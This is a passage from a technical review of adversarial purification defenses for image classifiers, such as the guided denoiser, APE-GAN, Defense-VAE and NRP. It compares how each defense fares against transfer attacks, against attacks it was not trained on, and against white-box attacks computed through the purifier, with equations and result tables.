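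They started from the observation that defended models seem to look at different parts of a picture than ordinary classifiers do. Heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction were similar for three ordinary networks and different for four defended ones. A perturbation that depends on exactly where an ordinary network looks may therefore miss. Dong and colleagues wanted one that would still work if the picture moved by a few pixels, so they maximized the average loss over shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction, that would take 225 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to slightly shifted pictures, so they computed a single gradient and blurred it with a 15-by-15 kernel W, which gives nearly the same result:

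x′ = x + ε · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y) )

The same blurring can be added to any attack that uses gradients. Dong and colleagues tested it on the competition's 1,000 development images at a budget of 16/255. The next table gives the attacks' success rates against the winning denoiser entry, without and with blurring. The last row is for attacks on all four source networks together.

| Source network | FGSM | Momentum | Random resizing |
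|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.1% → 18.4% | 6.9% → 25.7% | 9.7% → 38.3% |
| Inception v4 | 2.6% → 18.1% | 9.6% → 27.8% | 14.6% → 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 3.9% → 25.4% | 19.6% → 45.1% | 32.4% → 58.7% |
| ResNet-152 (v2) | 3.6% → 24.4% | 15.1% → 31.8% | 32.6% → 51.8% |
| All four | 4.9% → 29.9% | 38.6% → 73.3% | 57.7% → 82.6% |

All four source networks were ordinary classifiers without adversarial training, and the attack used no information about the denoisers. On FGSM images made with Inception v3, the denoiser entry had the lowest error of the eight defenses in the study, at 2.1%. That figure includes any mistakes the defense would have made on clean pictures, so it is further evidence that the competition's images were easy to classify. Against the strongest attack, the eight defenses had error rates between 78.0% and 84.8%, with the denoiser entry in the middle of that range.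 Dong and colleagues concluded that none of these defenses was secure enough for real use.

Their explanation, that defended models look at different regions, is plausible but untested for the denoiser in particular. Blurring the gradient also makes the perturbation much smoother, and a denoiser trained mostly on the fine-grained noise of FGSM and iterated FGSM may fail to remove it. There was a hint of this in 2017. The developer of the fourth-placed defense reported that smoothed adversarial images, which appeared during the competition, could fool smoothing defenses like the median filter 50% to 60% of the time.

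Even without blurring, these success rates are much higher than those Xie and colleagues measured. The momentum attack fooled the denoiser entry on 38.6% of images here and 14.9% in their study. Much of the difference probably comes from the perturbation budget, since on average only a quarter of their images had the full 16/255. They also used different source networks, attacking eight classifiers, four of them adversarially trained, in ten steps. That may have left less room to find a perturbation that works on every network. The comparison suggests that the smaller budgets also helped the denoiser's competition score.

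Newer papers on transfer attacks still use the guided denoiser as a standard target, usually alongside adversarially trained classifiers and more recent purifiers. It remains fairly hard to fool with older attacks computed on a single source model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates for attacks computed on Inception v3.

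In the 2025 paper, the random-resizing attack fooled the denoiser on 6.9% of images, the lowest rate among the seven defenses. The blurred-gradient attack fooled it on 16.9%, about the average for the seven.

Stronger attacks do better, though several papers publish only averages over many defenses. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports an average success rate of 59.8% over seven defenses, including the guided denoiser, compared with 58.8% for the best earlier attack it tested. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports an average of 69.0% over nine defended settings, and reports that its attack had the highest success rate against the guided denoiser among the attacks compared. The two averages cover different sets of defenses, so they don't show that one attack is better than the other. They are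 also a poor guide to the success rate against the denoiser, because rates can vary widely within a set. In the second paper they ranged from 35.8% against randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, to 96.2% against an adversarially trained network.

The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) includes the guided denoiser as one of five standard defenses and by default generates the attacks on a 50-layer ResNet. A test against the denoiser now means something different than it did in 2017, because the denoiser's code has been public for years. Anyone developing a transfer attack can test the attack on the denoiser repeatedly and keep the settings that work best, which the attackers in 2017 could not do.

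## Do trained purifiers stop attacks they were not trained on?

Purifiers usually work against new attacks that change images in much the same way as the attacks they were trained on. They often fail when the changes are larger or of a different kind. The attackers in this section know nothing about the purifier, so these failures come from the attack itself.

### A missing attack algorithm

Li and Ji thought new attacks would almost certainly appear after a defender deployed Defense-VAE. To simulate this on Fashion-MNIST, they trained the purifier on two of their three attacks and tested it on the third. Each range in the table covers four classifiers.

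| Attack in the test | Accuracy, attack missing from training | Accuracy, all three attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.4–88.0% | 74.4–89.7% |
| RAND+FGSM | 73.6–88.2% | 73.9–89.4% |
| C&W | 30.8–44.5% | 73.7–87.5% |
| C&W, with DeepFool images added to training | 71.6–85.2% | 73.7–87.5% |

The figures in the last column match those for the variant with a retrained classifier, so the other column probably comes from that variant too.

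Leaving either FGSM or RAND+FGSM out of training lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but the purifier still trained on the other, and the two attacks are nearly the same. In the tests, the random shift in RAND+FGSM used only 0.05 of the 0.3 perturbation budget.

Leaving C&W out of training lowered accuracy on C&W images by 39 to 55 percentage points. The purifier still helped, since the undefended classifiers got only 7.7% to 18.7% of these images right, but it lost most of its benefit. Li and Ji suggest that C&W perturbations have a different pattern, since C&W, unlike FGSM, spreads its changes unevenly over the image.

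Adding DeepFool images to the training set brought accuracy back to within 2.3 points of the full version. Li and Ji chose DeepFool because they knew C&W was the missing attack and the two are similar. A defender can choose training images this way only after seeing a new attack, so the experiment shows only that retraining can repair a purifier.

APE-GAN seems to contradict the C&W result, since its error on C&W digits was only 1.5% even though Shen and colleagues trained it on FGSM alone. The datasets differ, but the C&W attacks may also have been quite different. Shen and colleagues used κ = 0, and their adversarial images were easy to disturb. Li and Ji used high learning rates for their training images, and perhaps for their test images, which probably produced much larger perturbations.

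APE-GAN also helped against an attack with one more step than those in its training data. Shen and colleagues put it in front of adversarially trained classifiers and tested them on two-step iterated FGSM. APE-GAN cut the error from 84.7% to 4.5% on digits with a step size of 0.3, and from 72.6% to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.1.

### Larger budgets

Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, then also tested it on FGSM images with larger budgets. The table gives the error rates.

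| Budget in the test | MNIST, classifier alone | MNIST, APE-GAN | CIFAR-10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.9% | 0.8% | 77.8% | 26.4% |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 1.1% | 84.7% | 45.2% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 2.8% | 86.3% | 55.9% |
| 0.4 | 98.0% | 21.0% | 87.2% | 63.4% |

On MNIST, APE-GAN did well at every perturbation budget up to the one it was trained on, but at the next larger budget the error was more than seven times as high. On CIFAR-10, the error rose by 19 percentage points when the budget doubled.

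Some loss at large budgets is unavoidable. Purification is underdetermined because different clean images can have the same adversarial image, a problem described in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021). Two images can share an adversarial image when they differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, and no purifier can then restore both. On MNIST, most pairs of different digits probably have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they can't share an adversarial image until ε reaches 0.5, when a uniformly grey picture is within the budget of every digit. At 0.4, a better purifier could still have told most digits apart.

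CIFAR-10 images have less contrast than MNIST images. At a perturbation size of 0.4, the sets of possible perturbed versions of two images overlap unless some colour value differs by more than 0.8 between them, and many pairs probably don't differ that much. The 63.4% error is therefore weaker evidence against APE-GAN than the jump in error on MNIST.

On ImageNet, with APE-GAN trained at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the classifier's error under FGSM rose by only 4.4 points, from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255. But the undefended classifier's error rose by only 2.6 points over the same range, so the larger budget hardly made FGSM stronger.

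Liao and colleagues tested the guided denoiser only against the two attack algorithms used in its training, at perturbation sizes within the training range, even in their transfer tests. Their results therefore don't show whether it stops attacks it was not trained on. They acknowledge that the denoiser depends on how representative its training attacks are, and they suggest adding other kinds, such as images from neural networks trained to produce attacks.

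In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this on small images. They trained their own versions of the guided denoiser and APE-GAN on clean images and PGD images, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Raising the MNIST budget to 0.4 increased the guided denoiser's error from 1.9% to 75.8% on PGD images and from 2.4% to 90.3% on AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. APE-GAN's error on PGD images started higher but rose less, from 8.8% to 34.9%. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget to 0.05, about 13/255, increased the guided denoiser's error on PGD images from 39.4% to 58.0%.

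### Other kinds of change

A new attack may also measure the size of a change differently. Shen and colleagues tested APE-GAN on two L0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change but not by how much. These were the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and an L0 version of C&W. JSMA repeatedly changes the pixel it estimates has the most influence on the classification, until the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. On MNIST, APE-GAN's error was 38.6% on JSMA images and 27.0% on L0 C&W images, compared with 1.2% to 2.8% on the five other attacks.

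A likely reason is that FGSM at 0.3 never changes a pixel by more than 0.3. A black pixel that an L0 attack has turned white looks like ink, and APE-GAN was not trained to remove ink. Combining APE-GAN with an adversarially trained classifier lowered the errors on the L0 attacks to 21.0% and 9.5%, still well above the errors on the other attacks. The gap between the L0 attacks and the others was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the L0 attacks caused 38.3% and 46.9% errors and the others 19.2% to 32.2%. On ImageNet there was no consistent gap.

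L2 attacks seem to be less of a problem for purifiers trained on L∞ attacks, since both kinds of attack usually spread small changes over many pixels. Dong and colleagues repeated some of their transfer attacks with an L2 limit. The momentum attack, computed on Inception v3, fooled the competition-winning denoiser entry on 7.8% of images, and on 14.0% when its gradient was blurred. Both rates were among the lowest for the eight defenses.

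Zhou and colleagues added two attacks whose changes aren't measured with the usual norms. A spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. In a Wasserstein attack, the size of a change depends on how much pixel intensity moves and how far. The next table gives error rates for their versions of the two purifiers, which were trained only on PGD attacks. They tested attacks through the purifier separately, so these attacks apparently targeted the classifier alone.

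| Attack | Guided denoiser, MNIST | APE-GAN, MNIST | Guided denoiser, CIFAR-10 | APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (in training) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| C&W | 1.7% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| JSMA | 50.6% | 36.5% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Spatial | 21.3% | 16.6% | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| Wasserstein | 50.4% | 34.0% | 37.7% | 42.8% |

On MNIST, the guided denoiser almost eliminated errors on PGD and C&W images but got about half of the JSMA and Wasserstein images wrong. APE-GAN's 36.5% on JSMA is close to the 38.6% that Shen and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar attacks look no worse than PGD, mainly because both purifiers did badly on PGD.

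Training on more varied attacks didn't help against JSMA. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one of the two PGD training attacks with an attack that minimizes L2 distance, error rates on digits attacked with JSMA rose slightly, to 53.7% for the guided denoiser and 38.0% for APE-GAN.

A purifier can make more errors on a new pattern even when it was trained on other patterns from the same algorithm. Zhou and colleagues also trained APE-GAN on traffic signs with two sets of adversarial stickers, then tested it on two other sets from the same algorithm. Its error was 8.3% and 5.4% on the stickers it was trained on, but 21.6% and 24.7% on the new ones.

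### Average loss and worst-case loss

These failures follow from what the purifiers learn to minimize. Suppose the defender has K attacks, a₁ to a_K. Leaving aside the extra terms in particular designs, training looks for the purifier D that minimizes

(1/K) · Σₖ E[ distance( D(aₖ(x)), x ) ]

where E is the average over clean images. Robustness depends instead on the worst-case loss, which Uesato and colleagues call the adversarial risk and write as

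R(m) = E[ max J(m(x′), y) ], over all x′ within distance ε of x

For a defended model, m(x′) is f(D(x′)). A test measures only the loss on the output of some attack a:

R̂(m, a) = E[ J(m(a(x)), y) ]

This is the surrogate risk, and the gap between the two is the model's obscurity to the attack:

R(m) − R̂(m, a)

The surrogate risk is always too low unless the attack finds the worst image every time. Testing more images doesn't correct this bias, though it does correct an ordinary test loss that is too high or too low by chance.

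The training objective differs from the adversarial risk in two ways. It averages over attacks, so a purifier can score well while failing badly on an unusual one. It also covers very few of the possible changes. An attacker who moves each of a digit's 784 pixels to one end of its allowed range has 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) combinations to choose from, while Defense-VAE was trained on twelve attacked copies of each image. Training could still work if a purifier that handles those twelve also handled the rest, but the sharp rises in error on MNIST show that this isn't guaranteed.

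Held-out tests are therefore much better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out, because any attack within the budget gives only a lower limit on the adversarial risk. A high error on a new attack proves that the purifier is vulnerable, but a low error doesn't prove that it is robust. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would detect adversarial images if they existed. At a budget of 2/255, the guided denoiser kept 75% accuracy on the original kind of attack but 0% under their white-box attack. They call this gap the defense's obscurity, which here is 75 percentage points of accuracy.

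### One training attack to represent many

A purifier that can't train on every attack might train on one that resembles most of them. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) took this approach with the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They noticed that attacks that transfer well between classifiers also change the classifiers' internal features a lot. Running iterated FGSM on Inception v3 for more iterations produced images that changed the features less and fooled Inception v4 less often. Adding momentum to the attack prevented both declines.

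Their training attack therefore ignores class labels. It changes the image to move the features of a fixed network as far as possible from their original values:

maximize ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here F is the output of a layer in VGG, an older image classifier. The attack first adds random noise, because otherwise there is no difference in features to increase. The purifier learns to restore the original features, with small additional penalties for pixel error and for images that a discriminator can tell from clean ones. Naseer and colleagues left out the guided denoiser's direct connection from input to output, because it could carry the perturbation through. They trained on 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO and tested on ImageNet-style photographs.

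The table gives attack success rates for adversarial images computed against four ordinary classifiers together, with perturbation budgets of up to 16/255. The guided denoiser's figures come from earlier work by Dong and colleagues.

| Attack | Guided denoiser | APE-GAN | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 32.0% | 3.7% |
| FGSM, blurred gradient | 29.9% | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 44.6% | 10.1% |
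| Momentum, blurred gradient | 73.3% | 69.3% | 27.8% |
| Random resizing | 57.7% | 59.6% | 11.4% |
| Random resizing, blurred gradient | 82.6% | 74.5% | 31.9% |

NRP was not trained on any of these attacks and did best against all six. Naseer and colleagues describe the last result as a reduction from the previous state of the art's 82.6% to 31.9%, but APE-GAN had already reached 74.5% in their own comparison. They also seem to have copied two of the guided denoiser's figures into the wrong place, which makes the denoiser look worse on attacks computed on Inception v4, though correcting both points would not change the ranking.

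Part of NRP's advantage comes from the classifier it was paired with, an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The purifier clearly helped too. On adversarial images made from a ResNet-152 with the random-resizing attack, the classifier misclassified 28.5% by itself and about 6% with NRP.

When Naseer and colleagues trained the same kind of purifier on Gaussian noise, it did little against blurred-gradient attacks. Training it on FGSM images worked somewhat better, and training it on images from their own feature attack worked best.

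NRP also defended against perturbations from a neural network trained to generate attacks. At 16/255, three versions of this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to between 23.7% and 56.6%, and NRP restored it to at least 94.1%. NRP lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. With no further training, it also protected a network that locates objects in photographs.

Naseer and colleagues kept all these attacks within an L∞ budget, so the results don't show whether NRP can handle L0 or spatial attacks. They call their method adversarial training, but the attack maximizes the change in VGG's features without passing through the purifier, so the training images don't adapt as the purifier improves. The objective is therefore still a surrogate risk, though with a better attack. Researchers still test transfer attacks against NRP, including in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026).

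### Hiding the type of attack

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the purifier ignore differences between attacks. In their adversarial noise removing network (ARN), an encoder turns the attacked image into a list of features, and a decoder rebuilds the clean image from them. A separate network predicts from the features which attack produced the image. The encoder learns to make that prediction no better than chance, with probability 1/K for each of the K training attacks, so the features should describe the picture and not the attack.

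This can only remove differences that appear in the training data, so a new kind of attack could still produce unfamiliar features. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls every attack's features towards the same bell curve, much like the KL term in Defense-VAE. When they removed the penalty, accuracy on spatial attacks fell considerably.

ARN did better than the guided denoiser and APE-GAN on nearly all unseen attacks. On MNIST, its error was 16.8% on JSMA images, 9.1% on spatial attacks and 15.3% on PGD images at the larger budget of 0.4. On the traffic signs, its error was 3.7% to 5.5% on familiar stickers and 6.0% to 6.9% on new ones. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller. ARN misclassified 35.5% of JSMA images there, compared with 38.7% for the guided denoiser, and it misclassified 49.5% of PGD images at the larger budget.

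These results support a narrower claim than that purification works regardless of the attack. In the main experiments, the encoder had little variety to learn from because its two training attacks, targeted and untargeted PGD, are very similar. ARN's error also rose from 1.9% at the perturbation budget used in training to 15.3% at a budget of 0.4.

Adding spatial attacks to the training data lowered the error on spatial digits from 9.1% to 6.5% and on Wasserstein digits from 25.8% to 16.3%, but nearly doubled the error on PGD digits, from 1.9% to 3.7%. Zhou and colleagues advise choosing training attacks that roughly cover the ones a defender expects, and retraining when new attacks appear. Li and Ji's experiment with DeepFool had already led to similar advice.

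### Training without attacked images

Many newer purifiers are not trained on attacks at all. Most use diffusion models, which learn to generate clean images by removing random noise step by step. The purifier adds some noise to the incoming image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a method that instead rebuilds images from a compact mathematical representation. The paper reports average accuracy on attacked images 26.45% higher than adversarial training across different norms, and 9.39% higher than other purifiers across several attacks.

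A purifier trained without attacks can't overfit to them, but the size of the perturbation still matters. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, notes that such methods often add little noise to keep ordinary images recognizable, which limits them against strong attacks. Diffusion purifiers can also share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks computed through one purifier also worked against others.

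## How were these defenses broken by attacking through the denoiser?

An attacker who has the denoiser's weights can run ordinary attacks on the whole defended model, f(D(x)), instead of on the classifier f alone. Researchers did this to APE-GAN and the guided denoiser in 2017 and 2018 and fooled both on nearly every test image.

### The gradient through the purifier

FGSM, PGD and C&W all follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the image. Write z = D(x) for the purified image. By the chain rule, the gradient for the defended model is

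∇ₓ J(f(D(x)), y) = (∂D/∂x)ᵀ · g, where g = ∇_z J(f(z), y)

Here g measures how the loss changes with each pixel of the purified image. The purifier's Jacobian, ∂D/∂x, measures how each pixel of the purified image changes with each pixel of the input. The product of g and the Jacobian gives the effect of each input pixel on the loss.

For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the denoiser's Jacobian has about 72 billion entries, but the attacker does not have to compute it in full. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes its product with the classifier's gradient in one backward pass. To train the guided denoiser, Liao and colleagues already sent the gradient from the classifier's outputs back through the classifier and into the denoiser. An attacker carries it on to the image, then changes the pixels instead of the weights.

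PGD on the defended model starts from a random point x₀ within ε of the clean image and repeats these steps:

1. Purify the current image: zₜ = D(xₜ).
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image: gₜ = ∇_z J(f(zₜ), y).
3. Pass it back through the purifier: hₜ = (∂D/∂x)ᵀ · gₜ, with the Jacobian taken at xₜ.
4. Move the image and return it to the budget: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(hₜ) ).

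An oblivious attacker never runs the purifier. That attacker follows ∇ₓ J(f(xₜ), y), which is the gradient of a different function.

The guided denoiser's design makes the gradient especially easy to use. Its U-Net estimates the perturbation d(x) and subtracts it, so D(x) = x − d(x), and the gradient becomes

hₜ = gₜ − (∂d/∂x)ᵀ · gₜ

The classifier's own gradient reaches the image directly through the first term, even if the derivatives inside the U-Net are very small.

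If the purifier D returned the clean image for every x′ within the budget, it would be constant there, so its Jacobian would be zero and the attacker would have no gradient to follow. Training on pairs doesn't come close to guaranteeing this, because it pushes D towards the right output at only a few points around each clean image and doesn't limit how fast the output changes between them.

### An example with two pixels

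A simple example shows how a purifier can fit its training pairs perfectly and still add no protection. Each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose values may be negative. There are two clean images, (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class. The classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂ and outputs its sign, so it classifies both images correctly.

An FGSM attacker with ε = 0.6 lowers both pixels of (1, 0), because lowering either one lowers the score. This gives (0.4, −0.6), which has a score of −0.2, so the classifier misclassifies it. By symmetry, (−1, 0) becomes (−0.4, 0.6), which the classifier also misclassifies.

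The defender looks for a linear purifier that returns both attacked images to the clean ones and leaves the clean ones alone. Only one fits these pairs exactly:

D(x) = (x₁ − x₂, 0)

It also restores FGSM images made with any other budget, because it always maps (1 − ε, −ε) to (1, 0). So testing it on FGSM at larger budgets would not reveal a problem.

A white-box attacker differentiates through the purifier. The classifier's gradient is (1, 1) and the purifier's Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so the gradient of the defended model's score is their product, (1, −1). To lower that score, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂, changing the input from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6). The purifier maps this to (−0.2, 0), and the defended model misclassifies it.

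| Image | Score of the bare classifier | Purified image | Score of the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| FGSM on the bare classifier, (0.4, −0.6) | −0.2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| FGSM through the purifier, (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 |

Without the purifier, the classifier gives the new attacked image the same score as the clean one, so the purifier causes the error. The purifier also increases the distance from the clean image, from 0.85 for the attacked image to 1.2 for the purified one.

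The lowest score an attacker can reach from (1, 0) is 1 − 2ε for both systems. Against the bare classifier, the attacker lowers both pixels. Against the defended model, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Both systems fail once ε passes 0.5, when this score becomes negative. The purifier reversed the direction in which the attacker must move the second pixel but did not reduce the effect of moving it.

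The purifier D(x) = (x₁, 0) does better in this example because it discards the second pixel. The defended model then resists attack until ε reaches 1, where an attacker can move both clean images to the same point and no defense can tell them apart. But this purifier turns (0.4, −0.6) into (0.4, 0), so it fits the training pairs worse than the earlier one, which added no robustness, and a defender choosing between them by training error would pick the less robust one.

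### APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner were studying MagNet when they noticed that APE-GAN was very similar, and they added it to their tests. They used the code that Shen and colleagues had released and ran the C&W attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The only change was in the loss, where the attacked image now passes through the generator G before it reaches the classifier's logits Z:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max{Z(G(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(G(x′))ₜ , 0 )

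The attack targeted the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a wrong label t picked at random for each, and reached the chosen label on every image. Shen and colleagues had reported an error of only 1.5% on C&W adversarial digits with APE-GAN, but their attack used the classifier's output on the image before denoising, Z(x′), instead of its output after denoising, Z(G(x′)).

Since the attack always succeeds, the size of the change is a better measure of what APE-GAN added.

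| Dataset | Mean L2 change, classifier alone | Mean L2 change, with APE-GAN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

The changes to CIFAR-10 images are tiny with or without APE-GAN, even though the increase looks large. An L2 change of 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 3.3/255, compared with about 2/255 without APE-GAN. These averages are upper limits, because a better search might find smaller changes that work.

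APE-GAN did at least make the attacker's job slightly harder, whereas Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had made it easier.

Carlini and Wagner then measured how far the images were from the originals before and after restoration. The average distance was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for the restored ones, so the attack had found changes that the generator enlarged, as in the two-pixel example. In the pictures they show, faint lines in the attacked image become more pronounced after restoration.

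They don't say which dataset or unit these distances refer to, and 4.3 matches neither average in the table. The distances may be squared distances on MNIST, since the attack minimizes the squared distance and 2.17² is about 4.7, which is close to 4.3. If so, the restored images were about 16% further from the originals than the attacked images were. Otherwise, they were about 35% further.

Kang and colleagues later ran a PGD attack on their own version of APE-GAN, and almost no CIFAR-10 image was still classified correctly. The earlier failure is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of the released code.

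### The guided denoiser

Two groups attacked the guided denoiser in 2018. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind first repeated the original kind of test, computing attacks on the undefended classifier with a budget of 2/255 and passing the images through the denoiser. Accuracy was 75%, close to the 76.2% that Liao and colleagues reported on clean images, which shows that DeepMind's copy of the defense worked as originally described.

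They then treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and ran PGD on it. Instead of cross-entropy, they minimized the margin between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit:

m(x′)_y − max{m(x′)ⱼ : j ≠ y}

m is the defended model, and the margin becomes negative when the model misclassifies the image. The attack started from a random perturbation within the allowed limit and used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size, because it tends to converge faster here than plain gradient steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

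The second attack is in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Athalye and Carlini used the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released, and ran unmodified PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and when they aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, the attack reached it every time.

The targeted result is more serious. ImageNet has many similar classes, including dozens of dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by swapping one breed for another. A successful targeted attack makes the defended model output whichever of the 999 wrong labels the attacker chooses.

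Liao and colleagues tested the guided denoiser at both 4/255 and 16/255, so in its case Athalye and Carlini aren't quite right to call 4/255 a stricter limit than the original papers considered. At 4/255, the logit guided denoiser had kept 75.2% accuracy on oblivious attacks. Uesato and colleagues needed a budget of only 2/255 for their attack.

Neither paper describes an attack on the full competition entry. The chain rule applies to it too, since the gradient of its averaged logits is the average of the individual models' logit gradients. However, its two adversarially trained classifiers might have required a somewhat larger perturbation.

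### Purifiers that are harder to differentiate

The guided denoiser is deterministic and fully differentiable. Other defenses from the same period had random or non-differentiable steps, and attackers got around them with methods that already existed.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe two of these methods in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense in the forward pass but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. For a denoising step, the substitute can often return its input unchanged, because a denoiser's output is close to its input. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws to handle randomness.

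A third method, SPSA, needs no gradient. The attacker randomly moves each pixel up or down by a small amount, then applies the opposite changes to the original image, and estimates the slope of the loss from the difference between the two outputs. Averaging many of these estimates gives a usable direction for changing the image.

| Defense | Obstacle to the gradient | Method | Accuracy, original kind of test | Accuracy, direct attack |
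|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet, 2/255) | None | PGD | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet, 2/255) | Random steps | Averaged gradient | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet, 2/255) | Not differentiable | SPSA | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Gradient vanishes over a long optimization | SPSA | 75% | about 10% |

These figures come from Uesato and colleagues. The guided denoiser did as well as any defense in the table under the original kind of test, but it was the easiest to attack directly. Athalye and Carlini found a similar contrast at 4/255. They needed BPDA to attack Pixel Deflection, a defense that swaps random pixels with their neighbours and then denoises the image, and their targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time. They counted an attack as a success only if the randomized defense gave the target label in nine out of ten runs.

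The attacks don't defeat every defense, so the zeros in the table can't be explained by the strength of the attacks alone. Uesato and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD images at 8/255. It kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and only 0.2% of images fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD.

### What the chain rule predicts for Defense-VAE

There appears to be no published attack on Defense-VAE and its classifier together. The network that Li and Ji describe has no obvious obstacle to one. Even its random draw, z = μ + σ·η, lets the gradient through, because the noise η doesn't depend on the image:

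∂z/∂x′ = ∂μ/∂x′ + η · ∂σ/∂x′

Li and Ji rely on this property to train the network. An attacker can use it to average the gradient over n draws of the noise, as in EOT:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ J( f(Dec(μ(x′) + σ(x′)·ηᵢ)), y )

where Dec is the decoder. If a defender removes the randomness by always using z = μ, the attack becomes ordinary PGD.

The chain rule shows that the gradient exists, but not how large a perturbation the attacker would need. Defense-VAE could be either harder or easier to attack than APE-GAN. For digits and clothing, the classifier sees only what the decoder reconstructs from 128 numbers, and the decoder has learned to produce only images that resemble its training data. The attacker therefore can't send an arbitrary pattern to the classifier and may have to make the decoder produce a different digit or an ambiguous one.

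The KL term in Defense-VAE's training loss pulls the codes for all images towards the same bell curve, which leaves less room between the codes for different digits. Nothing in training limits how fast the encoder's output changes when an attacker changes the pixels in a way not seen in training.

The closest measured case is in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022), which compares two ways of purifying images with an autoencoder. One passes the autoencoder's output directly to the classifier, as Defense-VAE does. The other, which the paper proposes, uses the autoencoder to adjust the image through an update rule. Under an attack computed through the autoencoder, the accuracy of the direct version "drops drastically", while the proposed method retains more accuracy. The autoencoder isn't variational, so this result supports the prediction but doesn't confirm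 it.

Defense-VAE's accuracy against a white-box attacker is unknown, but probably far below the 94.9% that Li and Ji report for attacked digits. The retrained and end-to-end versions of Defense-VAE would give the attacker the same kind of gradient.

### Should a defender plan for this attacker?

Liao and colleagues didn't claim that the guided denoiser would survive an attack through its own weights. Their abstract says that it makes the classifier more robust to white-box attacks, but they concede in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks".

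They consider black-box defense more important in practice, since researchers have already fooled real systems without access to their weights. For the same reason, they criticize defenses that hide gradients, which make white-box attacks harder but remain vulnerable to images computed on other models. The guided denoiser, by contrast, stopped many images computed on other models but did nothing to hinder an attacker who had its weights.

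Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". They say Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses fail even against it. They also say that many earlier defenses already withstand this attacker, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

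Much of the disagreement comes from the term "black-box". Liao and colleagues use it to mean an attack computed on a different classifier by someone who ignores the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini also use it for grey-box attacks, where the attacker can attack through a substitute denoiser. Neither group tested grey-box attacks; Athalye and Carlini tested only white-box ones.

Such a substitute would be easy to train. The classifier that guided the original is public, and the light training requirements that Liao and colleagues count as an advantage also help the attacker.

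The best evidence on this kind of attack concerns MagNet, whose inventors claimed security in exactly this setting and relied on a random choice among several autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for one change that would work on all of theirs at once:

Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

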